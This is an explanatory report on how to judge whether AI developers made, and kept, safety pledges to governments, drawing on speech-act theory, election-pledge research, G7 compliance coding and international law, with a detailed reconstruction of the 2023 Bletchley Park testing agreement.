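# Verifying whether an AI safety commitment was made and what it promised

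## Kinds of AI safety pledge and the questions to ask of them

An AI safety pledge is a promise to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety, made by an AI developer or attributed to one. For example, a developer might promise to let outsiders test a model before its release, or to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Companies have made such pledges to governments and the public since 2023, and nearly all are voluntary. Courts seldom decide whether a company kept its pledge, so journalists, researchers, officials and campaigners have to judge from public information.

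In the spring of 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of breaking a promise to Britain to let the UK AI Safety Institute, a new government testing body, examine their models before release. The center made the accusation in its newsletter, based on a report in Politico and an announcement by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, at a summit in November 2023. Readers who looked for the promise found a speech, a press release and a summary of a meeting, but no text in which any company agreed to hand over an unreleased model.

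The missing text mattered because the newsletter drew a general conclusion from the case, that "AI companies should not be trusted to follow through on safety commitments" when these conflict with business interests, and then argued for binding law. The conclusion may well be right, but this case supports it only if the companies had promised what they then failed to do. After readers objected, the newsletter's author rewrote its first paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

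Falsely accusing a company of breaking a safety commitment harms more than that company. If observers blame a firm that promised nothing as harshly as one that broke its promise, keeping a promise gives a firm little protection, and making one only exposes it to blame. The next company would then be prudent to promise nothing, or to make a promise too vague to break.

If nobody establishes whether a company made a commitment, the company can leave a flattering rumour uncorrected and take the credit while it is useful (good press, a seat at the summit, perhaps less demand for a law). Once a test threatens to delay a launch, it can say it never agreed to anything. Politicians can also gain from the uncertainty. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" and got a headline that day, whatever the companies had actually undertaken. An observer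 who demands a signed text before criticising anyone will make few false accusations but miss many evasions. Taking every minister's word would catch more evasions but lead to more false accusations.

### Four questions

Quarrels about broken promises tend to run together four questions that need separate answers:

1. Did anyone make a commitment?
2. Who made it, and to whom?
3. What did it require?
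4. Did they keep it?

In this report, "commitment" has a narrower meaning than in the press. A pledge is a reported or alleged promise that nobody has yet verified. It counts as a commitment once there is confirmation that an identifiable party promised to do, or not to do, something definite.

Whether anyone made a commitment often depends on what "agree" means, because people can agree to do something or agree that something is true. In *First AI Safety Summit*, UK AISI's short account of the November 2023 meeting, leaders and companies "agreed on" the importance of testing. A company can sincerely hold that opinion without being obliged to test anything.

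The parties to a pledge can be hard to identify. Companies belong to groups and change hands. xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026, but when the White House listed the same six signatories in December, it named SpaceX instead of xAI. Recipients change too. If a later government renames an agency and gives it a different mission, someone has to work out whether a company's promise to that agency still applies. It also matters who received the promise because the recipient can release the company from it, possibly in private, and an outsider may then mistake the waiver for a breach. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Meta had replied to its critics by arguing that an American firm need comply only with American regulations. That argument concerns whom Meta answered to and doesn't establish what Meta had said.

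To know what a commitment required, an observer needs at least the promised action, the models it covers, the date and any escape clause. Some pledges supply only half of these. In December 2026 the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. That requirement is clear, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Two standards apply to a commitment's wording. Its letter is what the words require on their ordinary meaning, and its spirit is the purpose both sides could see it served when they made it.

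Readers can ask whether a company kept its commitment only after establishing that the company made it and what it promised. Answering that question takes evidence of what the company did, which is often scarcer than evidence of what it said. Unreleased models are secret almost by definition, and so are most tests of them. Whether a company has broken a commitment also depends on the date. Lacking an auditor in early December 2026, for example, did not break any commitment.

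A company may be at fault even if it made no commitment. For example, releasing a powerful model without outside testing may be reckless even if the company never promised such testing. But a critic would then have to argue that the benefits of outside testing outweigh its drawbacks, rather than accuse the company of breaking a promise.

### Terms that recur in the pledges

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, but pledges define the term differently. The definition that companies accepted at Seoul in 2024, quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes a model slightly behind the leaders, and every model will eventually stop qualifying. A company accused of releasing an untested frontier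 model might therefore reply that the model didn't meet the definition.

Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body tests a model before its release. The term doesn't specify how long the tester gets or how much the tester sees. The length of time alone can be disputed. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft US executive order of May 2026 provided for a 90-day review of new frontier models, and that the order President Trump signed cut this to 30 days after pushback from industry. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2024 that companies worried such testing would leak trade secrets and slow down releases. The tester also doesn't have to be a government. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets pre-deployment access at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*,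 so a company can truthfully say "we had the model tested externally before launch" without having given any government access.

Two government bodies appear in most of the disputes. One is the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the first state-backed body devoted to evaluating the safety of advanced models; seven other countries had followed within two years. UK AISI is not a regulator and has needed companies' consent to access unreleased models, so whether a company had promised that access mattered a great deal in 2024.

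Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. An early staff member told Lawfare that the government decided to create the institute in October 2023 and established it the following February, with a mandate that covered guidelines, research and pre-deployment testing. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In 2026, after a year of dismantling the previous administration's safety arrangements, the Trump administration began to rebuild a version of early model testing. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, attributed the reversal to national security pressure and election-year politics.

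Companies also publish their own safety frameworks and model cards. A safety framework is a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, such as substantial help with biological weapons, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain protections in place by the time a model shows it. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that a developer whose protections aren't ready halts further work on capabilities until they are. A model card, which some companies call a system card, describes a single model and its safety testing. It is often the only place where an outsider can learn whether anyone outside the company tested the model, and when.

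### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023, White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, listed in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
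- 2 November 2023, Bletchley Park. At the first AI Safety Summit, on the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, ten governments, the European Union and a group of AI companies discussed testing, and the host published a statement of the outcome.
- 21 May 2024, Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. By 7 February 2025 further organisations had joined the list, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
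- 29 September 2026, White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI), on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The first deadlines followed on 3 December.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in all four pledges. Amazon and Microsoft took part in the first three but did not sign the 2026 accord. Of the four, only the Seoul pledge included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

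### Six forms of pledge

The form of a pledge determines how many of the four questions an outsider can answer from documents. A signed joint text is the easiest to check, because outsiders can inspect both the wording and the signatures. The accord of September 2026 is an example. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump had posted it online with a page of signatures, so its signatories cannot plausibly deny having made the pledge. Signatures do not make a text legally binding, though, and Trump claimed only that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase that Basu (2026) also recorded in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

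A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, and participants need not have signed it. Outsiders can read the host's wording and the list of those present, but they usually cannot tell who saw the draft, who asked for changes or who would have worded it differently. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the Bletchley summit's outcome on testing, is a chair's statement.

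A government press release is further from the company's own words, because the government chooses the verbs with publicity in mind. An outsider can inspect only the official account and any quotations that companies supplied for it. The December 2026 deadlines became public through a White House statement, so *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, attributes them to the White House throughout.

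News reports blur these forms, nearly always by making a pledge look firmer than the document behind it. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* described countries at the Bletchley session as "signatories" of an agreement, though the document Britain had published was a chair's statement. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) was more careful, noting on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the Seoul commitments as "signed". In the text itself, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British and South Korean governments "announced" that certain organisations "have agreed". Seoul falls somewhere between a joint text and a press release, because the full wording is public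 but the list of who accepted it comes from the two governments.

Cataloguers also struggle to classify these pledges. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists the Seoul commitments as proposed and not yet enacted, but its entry for the 2023 White House pledges, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, describes them as "enacted by a private-sector company", although in both cases a government had announced what companies had agreed to do.

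An executive's remark leaves, at best, a recording or a transcript. An outsider can check the words and their context, but must then judge whether the speaker meant to bind the company and had the authority to. A mild example appears in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, looked forward to "partnering closely" with the new British institute. A government official's remark about company commitments is different because it reports someone else's promise. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said it had commitments on testing from all the leading frontier developers. She was in a position to know, so her remark is decent evidence that some such promises existed, but it is poor evidence of their terms.

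An outsider knows who wrote a company policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (a well-known safety framework), and can read the whole text. They can also compare versions if someone has kept the old ones. But the company can rewrite the policy on its own, and it may be unclear whether the policy was ever a promise to anybody or only a description of current plans.

The last kind of pledge is a contract or other agreement whose text the parties keep private. Tech Policy Press reported that CAISI has testing agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These may well be the most exact pledges of all, with schedules, confidentiality terms and named contacts. But an outsider can inspect only the announcement that an agreement exists and, later, perhaps a line in a model card about a test done under it.

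## When a public statement counts as a commitment

A text can be public, signed and dated without containing a promise. Philosophers, political scientists and international lawyers have each developed tests for distinguishing promises from other statements about the future. These tests mostly give the same results for firm promises and empty phrases, but they differ on softly worded sentences and on how much it matters what the speaker meant.

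### Promises, predictions and hopes

The philosophical tests go back to J. L. Austin, a mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosopher who studied what people do by speaking. As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as an act that a person can perform by saying that they are doing it. People can resign or promise this way, but they cannot convince someone just by saying that they are doing so. Austin sorted speech acts into five classes and put promising and betting among the "commissives", in which speakers commit themselves to a course of action.

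The wording of a statement alone does not settle whether the speaker is promising, predicting or giving an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction or an order. Similarly, when a developer says that a government institute will test its next model, the developer may be promising access or only predicting how its talks with the institute will end.

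The American philosopher John Searle, in *What is a Speech Act?*, looked for the rules that govern the word "promise". A university summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, lists five:

1. The speaker describes a future act of their own.
2. The hearer would prefer the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this.
3. It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it in the normal course of events.
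4. The speaker intends to do it.
5. Saying the words counts as taking on an obligation to do it.

A commitment must concern the speaker's own actions, which rules out many alleged AI pledges. A minister, for example, cannot promise on companies' behalf that they will open their models to testers. To establish that the companies made this commitment, an observer has to find their own words.

A statement of what someone will do is a promise rather than a threat if the hearer wants it done. This test is awkward to apply to a press release, whose many readers want different things. Safety campaigners may want a developer to delay a launch for testing, while its investors may not. It makes sense to ask what the person or body receiving the promise wanted.

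An observer can mostly ignore Searle's fourth rule, which seems to require knowing what the speaker intended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would be absurd to say "I promise to read *Middlemarch*, but I have no intention of doing so". A promise expresses an intention whether or not the speaker has one. Searle allowed for insincere promises, as long as the speaker means the words to make the speaker responsible for intending the act. A company that never planned to share its model can still have promised to share it.

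A promise differs from a prediction, a plan or an aspiration because the speaker takes on an obligation. A developer that says, "We expect the institute to have our model a month before launch," is making a prediction, which is wrong if the institute doesn't have the model by then. "We intend to give the institute our model" reports a plan. The developer may change the plan, though it perhaps owes an explanation to anyone who relied on it. "We hope to work with the institute one day" is an aspiration, which no particular event could contradict. If the developer has promised the model, it can change its mind only if the institute releases it from the promise. The words "we will" don't settle whether a statement is a promise, because people also use them for predictions and plans.

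### How political scientists identify a pledge

Researchers who study election pledges classify thousands of sentences and cannot investigate what each politician had in mind, so they rely much more on whether anyone could check the result. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The later journal version (Royed, Thomson and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns.

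In this research, a pledge is a statement that commits a party to one specific action or outcome, and researchers must be able to determine clearly whether it occurred. The statement must express commitment, but the wording can be mild. Thomson and colleagues accept "we support" and "we favor" alongside "we will" and "we promise to", provided the party's support is unequivocal. They reject "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" because no evidence could establish that a government had failed to do it.

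Searle's rules and pledge researchers' criteria can give opposite answers about whether a statement is a commitment. A developer that says "we favour giving the institute our next model before release" has expressed an attitude without accepting an obligation, but the sentence is specific enough for a pledge researcher to count. A developer that says "we promise to develop AI responsibly" has accepted an obligation, but one so vague that a pledge researcher would leave it out.

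Treating soft verbs leniently makes sense for manifestos. A party publishes a manifesto to tell voters what it would do in office, so readers can take "we favour lower fuel duty" as an offer to lower it. A company's blog post can serve various purposes, such as advertising, commenting on a bill or describing current practice, so anyone who applies the election researchers' definition to one should be slower than they are to accept "we support" as a commitment.

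Even trained researchers disagree about which statements qualify as pledges. Nine of them independently coded part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto, and together they marked 99 different statements as pledges. Thomson and colleagues found that, on average, two coders had both marked 74 percent of the 99, or about 73 statements. This measure is demanding because statements marked only by the other seven coders lower a pair's score. Two coders who marked exactly the same 80 statements would have scored only 81 percent.

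Agreement on identifying pledges was higher in tests within individual country studies, ranging from 80 percent in Ireland to 94 percent in Sweden. In a separate test, seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, using evidence collected by a specialist on each country, and pairs of researchers agreed 93 percent of the time. The measures aren't quite comparable, but identifying a pledge seems to be at least as contentious as deciding whether it was kept.

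*Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on the coding of election pledges, finds that the language of a pledge leaves room for interpretation even under the strict definition. Coders may give different weight to different parts of a sentence, a concept's meaning may not be obvious, and some words mean different things to different audiences. The words "share", "access" and "frontier" would all cause similar problems in an AI pledge.

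Ordinary listeners use a different test. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) describes three experiments in which about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark compared political statements that varied by speaker, wording and content. Respondents treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. Mueller argues in a doctoral thesis that this difference helps explain why most voters think politicians break their promises, even though studies find that parties keep a large share of them. Campaigners and AI companies may misunderstand each other in the same way, since a campaigner can honestly remember a promise in a speech that a researcher would have coded as containing none.

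### How the G7 Research Group reads a communiqué

AI summit texts are more like G7 communiqués than manifestos. Diplomats negotiate them line by line, and they mix decisions with compliments and statements of concern. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has scored governments on their summit promises since 1996, developed its definition of a commitment for "distinguishing firm agreements from the often vague language of communiqués". The group says it takes commitments from chair's summaries as well as joint declarations.

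The current definition is in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment is a public statement of intent that meets five criteria:

- It is discrete, with its own action or goal.
- It is precise enough to measure. "Peace" is usually too general, but "growth" will do, because people conventionally measure it by gross domestic product.
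- It binds the members politically, which depends largely on the verb.
- It concerns the future.
- It binds the members themselves, or institutions they control. "Developing countries should" is advice to somebody else.

The manual sorts verbs into three columns. "Commit", "promise", "will", "seek" and "intend to" indicate a commitment. "Support", "encourage" and "should" sometimes indicate one. "Welcome", "urge", "look forward to" and "recognize the importance" do not. Coders also leave out statements that only set priorities, such as one calling sustainable development a critical concern.

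The manual lists "agree" as a commitment verb despite its double meaning, but elsewhere ranks it among the verbs with low binding force. A coder using only the first list would count a sentence saying summit guests agreed that testing matters as a commitment. The requirement of a discrete and measurable action should exclude that sentence, so the verb list is safe to use only together with the other criteria.

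The group is sometimes generous about what it counts as a commitment. In one example from the manual, dated April 2014, the G7 leaders said that the door remained open to a diplomatic solution in Ukraine and urged Russia to join them in committing to that path. The manual treats the two sentences together as a commitment, but an election researcher would struggle to say what evidence could show that the leaders had broken it.

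The verb lists also change between editions. In the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), "must" and "need to address" were among the verbs that only sometimes indicate a commitment. By 2026 both had moved to the list of verbs that do indicate one. Anyone who uses this method to count the commitments in an AI summit text should therefore name the edition, because the total can rise even if no company promises more.

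Political scientists also differ from Searle over promises to carry on as before. His third rule seems to exclude promises to do what everyone already expects. The Toronto researchers count statements that use "continue to" as commitments, reasoning that a promise to maintain a practice limits the freedom to abandon it. Election researchers likewise count pledges to keep a policy unchanged. The political scientists' rule is better for AI because a developer that already gives outside testers its models may stop when a competitor gets ahead, so testers can't take continued access for granted without a promise.

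### When a state's words bind it

International lawyers have gone furthest in constructing a commitment from scattered remarks. The main precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above French Polynesia since 1966. Australia sued in May 1973 to make it stop, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and stayed away. Over the following year, however, its leaders made a series of statements elsewhere:

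- On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's tests were over.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would, "in the normal course of events, be the last of this type".
- On 25 July the president told a press conference he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last".
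- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to ensure this.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the United Nations General Assembly that France had taken steps to continue its programme underground the next year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice at a press conference that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. Someone observed that the embassy's phrase "in the normal course of events" was missing, and the minister confirmed the omission.

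None of these statements is a formal promise to Australia, and several only describe what France was able or preparing to do. The court treated them as a whole and held that France had undertaken to conduct no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

The court reasoned that a state becomes bound by its own declaration only if it means to be. It inferred France's intention from the content of the statements and the circumstances, including the fact that France had to assume other governments would take note and rely on them. France had also made the statements publicly, to the whole world, so no other state needed to accept the undertaking or give anything in return. Whether the statements were spoken or written made no essential difference.

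The speakers also needed authority. The court treated the president's public statements as acts of the French state because of his office, and it also counted statements by ministers acting under him. The defence minister's television interview might have carried little weight by itself, but it repeated a position the president had already taken.

Finally, the judges said that statements limiting a state's freedom call for a restrictive interpretation, so a doubtful phrase should be read as limiting the speaker less. They were not especially restrictive with France. The embassy's note contained an escape clause, "in the normal course of events", but the court decided that it did not qualify the later statements, partly because of the defence minister's answer to that remark at the press conference.

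Australia denied that it had received a promise. Its attorney-general told the Senate that the foreign minister's speech fell "far short" of an undertaking, because saying that tests will move underground is different from assuring people that no more will take place in the air. The International Court of Justice replied that it had to form its own view of what France meant. The judges split nine to six, and finding an undertaking also allowed the majority to close the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful. That is a reason to be cautious about using the judgment to piece together other commitments from separate statements.

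A similar argument failed in a later case. In 1975, while an African commission was mediating a border dispute between Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), Mali's president told the news agency France-Presse that even if the commission found that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital, "my Government will comply with the decision". Burkina Faso later argued that this statement had bound Mali to accept the commission's findings. Mali called it "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

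A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) sided with Mali on this point, although its head of state had spoken publicly and in firmer terms than most of the French statements. The judges said that everything depended on intention and that a declaration addressed to nobody in particular called for special caution. France could hardly have negotiated an agreement with Australia without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a unilateral statement was the natural way to commit itself. Mali and Upper Volta, by contrast, could have signed an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's conclusions but did not. The commission also had no power to make binding decisions and never finished its work.

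The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, condensed such cases into ten principles in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). A unilateral declaration, by which one party alone may bind itself, creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make one by virtue of their office, and other officials may have authority to do so within their own fields. The commission's commentary confirms that a series of statements can bind a state even if none would alone.

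Other governments' reactions count as evidence too. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers made statements about their nuclear weapons to the Conference on Disarmament. States without such weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. Reactions aren't conclusive, though. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests were binding, even though Australia had not accepted them as such.

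The principles also bar a state from arbitrarily revoking a binding declaration. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about revocation, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. These factors are also worth checking when an AI company rewrites its safety framework. The company has promised less if it said from the start that it would revise the framework than if outsiders had reason to treat the framework as fixed.

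### Why the rules carry over to companies only by analogy

The International Law Commission limited its principles to formal declarations that states make with the intent to create obligations under international law. An AI company cannot create such an obligation by talking to a journalist. A critic who says a chief executive's interview "binds" the company under *Nuclear Tests* is wrongly treating a comparison as a legal rule.

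The court let a state bind itself without receiving anything in return because states depend on trust in one another's declarations. Companies, however, operate under national laws, and English and American contract law normally requires something in return for an enforceable promise. Reading a state's declaration restrictively protects its freedom as a sovereign, whereas national courts often interpret a doubtful contract term against the party that wrote it. An observer could reasonably take either approach to a company's press release, but should apply the same one to every company.

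Authority is also harder to establish for a company than for a state. Foreign ministers speak for their countries because of their office, but a research director's power to commit a company depends on internal arrangements that outsiders rarely see. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that assesses technology companies' policies, counts a policy commitment only if it is a public statement of official policy approved at the company's highest level. Under its guidance in *G1. Policy Commitment*, the statement can appear in a formal policy document or another communication that reflects official policy. A researcher using that standard would exclude most interviews, including some that resemble the French president's press conference.

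The law is still useful as a way of examining evidence. An observer can ask whether a company's statements over several months are consistent, whether the speakers were senior enough, and whether the company could easily have signed something but chose not to. The answers help determine whether the company made a promise in the ordinary sense, but they don't settle whether it is legally liable.

### Three sentences compared

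Imagine that a developer publishes one of these sentences on its website:

- "We will share each frontier model with UK AISI before we release it."
- "We aim to share each frontier model with UK AISI before we release it."
- "We recognise the importance of sharing frontier models with government testers before release."

The grid below scores each sentence on six points. The trigger is the event that makes the promised act due, and the date is the developer's deadline for it.

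| | "We will share" | "We aim to share" | "We recognise the importance of sharing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Yes: the developer, about its own conduct | Yes: the developer, about its own conduct | Partly: the developer gives an opinion without saying who should share |
| Addressee | Yes: UK AISI | Yes: UK AISI | No: "government testers" could be in any country |
| Act | Partly: sharing, with no level of access stated | Partly: trying to share | No |
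| Trigger | Partly: the release of a "frontier model", which needs a definition | Partly: the same event, with the same gap | No |
| Date | Partly: before release, with no minimum period | Partly: before release, but only as a target | No |
| Testability | Yes: UK AISI either had the model before release or did not | Partly: a missed target does not prove that the developer never tried | No |

"We recognise the importance of sharing" does not count as a commitment under any of the approaches. In Searle's terms it is an assertion, the Toronto manual explicitly excludes the phrase, and neither an election researcher nor a lawyer would find a definite act in it.

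"We will share" counts as a commitment by nearly any standard, though a lawyer would still want to know who had approved it. But it promises little, because the developer could comply by handing over the model the evening before launch. Adding "at least 30 days" and a description of the access would strengthen the promise more than replacing "will" with a more emphatic verb.

The approaches treat "We aim to share" differently. Election researchers might count it as a commitment, since they accept soft wording and the outcome can be checked. The Toronto manual's columns don't include "aim to", but they list "seek" and "intend to" as commitment verbs, so a coder would probably count it too. Under Searle's rules, the developer has described its plan without taking on an obligation to share, and a lawyer reading the statement restrictively would agree. The fairest interpretation is a commitment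 to try, which the developer would break by making no attempt but not by making a serious attempt that fails. A critic who accuses the developer of breaking a promise to share would need a firmer statement from someone entitled to speak for the company, or a series of statements as consistent as the French ones.

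## The Bletchley Park testing agreement: reconstructing a pledge from speeches and summaries

The promise that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supposedly broke in 2024 is a good case for these tests. Nearly all the public evidence for it comes from the British government, whose ministers and officials described it many times, seldom in the same words. Reading their descriptions in date order shows where the stronger claims first appeared.

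### "Early or priority access", June 2023

Sunak (2023) made the first claim five months before the summit. Opening London Tech Week on 12 June, he announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

The announcement names the companies, unlike many later ones. But the wording is "early or priority" access, so a company could give only priority access, by moving British researchers to the front of the queue for a model it was already selling. Sunak gave no date and didn't say which models he meant.

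Reporters almost immediately described the pledge in firmer terms than Sunak had. Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, wrote the same day that the companies would share "early versions of new AI models". Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, described them as offering "early access to new foundation models". Both left out Sunak's "or priority" and added "new". A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) kept Sunak's wording and noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

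The terms of the pledge were apparently still unclear in November. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records evidence that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave to MPs on 8 November. He said the three labs had agreed to give access, but that the documents setting out the terms were very complex and "being negotiated". He also spoke of agreements "that we have" with the companies, under which they would not use the government's test questions in future models. So some terms probably existed by then, but negotiations were still unfinished five months after Sunak said the companies were committed.

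### The speech and the press release, 2 November 2023

In his closing speech at Bletchley Park, Sunak made two separate claims that later accounts usually merged. He first said that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release, and that the partnership was based on "a series of principles". A few lines later, he welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

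The landmark agreement involved many governments, and Britain published a text of the agreement's principles. The deeper access was for Britain alone and may have been a continuation of the June pledge, but nobody has published a text of it. The word "deepen" doesn't specify how much access a company had to add, or whether any of it had to come before a release.

Neither passage of the published speech names a company, but Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among those that had agreed to deepen access. Another report, which a forum commenter later quoted, referred to "eight companies" and then gave nine names. Sunak may have named some of them when taking questions, or the reporters may have worked from the guest list.

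The government's press release that day called the outcome a "plan" for safety testing. The government said companies and governments had "recognised" that both had a crucial role in testing, and had agreed that governments should make sure external testing happened. Only Sunak, in his quotation, called this a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release.

The press release also includes quotations from two companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launched, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed it and said he looked forward to working with it, but neither offered it a model to test. A second UK government release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, announced that the institute would test new types of frontier AI "before and after they are released". This was the government's plan for its own institute, not a promise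 by the companies.

### The chair's statement, verb by verb

The principles are in the chair's statement on safety testing, which is easy to confuse with the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries had agreed to the Declaration the day before, and no company was a party to it. The chair's statement names ten countries, the European Union and ten businesses. Clifford counted nine developers because the ten businesses include both Google and Google DeepMind.

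The table below sets out the main provisions, with what a participant would have to do to break each one.

| Who | Verb | What follows the verb | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies | "recognised the importance of" | Coming together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models | Nothing definite |
| Governments and companies | "acknowledged" | That someone must rigorously assess new models before and after deployment | Nothing, since this is a belief |
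| Developers | "have responsibility to" | Devise and conduct safety testing | Releasing a model without testing it |
| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that external evaluations take place | Perhaps ignoring external testing altogether |
| Governments | "plan" | Investing in public testing capacity and sharing results | Abandoning the plan |
| Governments and companies | "welcomed" | The creation of UK AISI | Nothing |
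| Governments and companies | "expressed the shared ambition" | Working together to put the session's outcomes into practice | Perhaps refusing all cooperation |

Toronto's coders would exclude the provisions that use "recognised the importance of" and "welcomed" because of those verbs alone. The passage on developers makes them responsible for designing and running safety tests, and also refers to technical ways to reduce risks and deal with vulnerabilities. Neither point mentions an outside tester, although Sunak had complained in his speech that only the companies had been testing new models until then.

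External testing comes up mainly in the passage on governments. The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but the sentence leaves out who should hand over the model and to whom. The word "access" does not appear in the UK government's text.

The qualifiers weaken the British claim further. Governments accepted a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries". For most of the companies present that meant the United States, and for Mistral it meant France. The clearest case for Britain was Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Governments would then plan to share the results with other countries where the developer was going to deploy the model. The passage describes a system in which the home government sees to the testing and the others receive its findings. An American company that dealt only with the American institute could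 fit within that system.

Evaluations were also to follow each country's "locally applicable legal frameworks". This gave UK AISI no new power, so it still needed the companies' consent. Another clause protects the responsibilities of governments in countries where models are deployed. It only preserves whatever powers those governments already have, though a British official might cite it as a reason for testing American models too.

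The passage that best supports the British reading is near the end, where the participants, directly after welcoming the new institute, "highlighted the mutual benefit" of working together on external evaluation of frontier systems before deployment. A company that objected in principle to government testing before release would presumably have objected to that sentence. But in it the participants only praise this work and do not promise to take part.

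### What Parliament heard

Six days after the summit, Clifford gave MPs a much firmer account. He told them the agreement "basically says" that before releasing their next generation of models, the companies will work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing for the most extreme risks. Dawn Butler, a member of the committee, asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access. Clifford told her she would see in the statement from the summit's second day that "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but the statement contains no such sentence. When the committee's chair asked whether all the developers had signed up to give access to their models, Clifford answered that all nine had "signed up".

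Clifford called the agreement non-binding and said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. He also said that Britain wasn't asking for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and wanted to test models in the form the public would use. Clifford had helped to run the negotiations, and his detailed, first-hand account suggests that he understood the companies to have promised something definite, even if he was wrong about where they had promised it.

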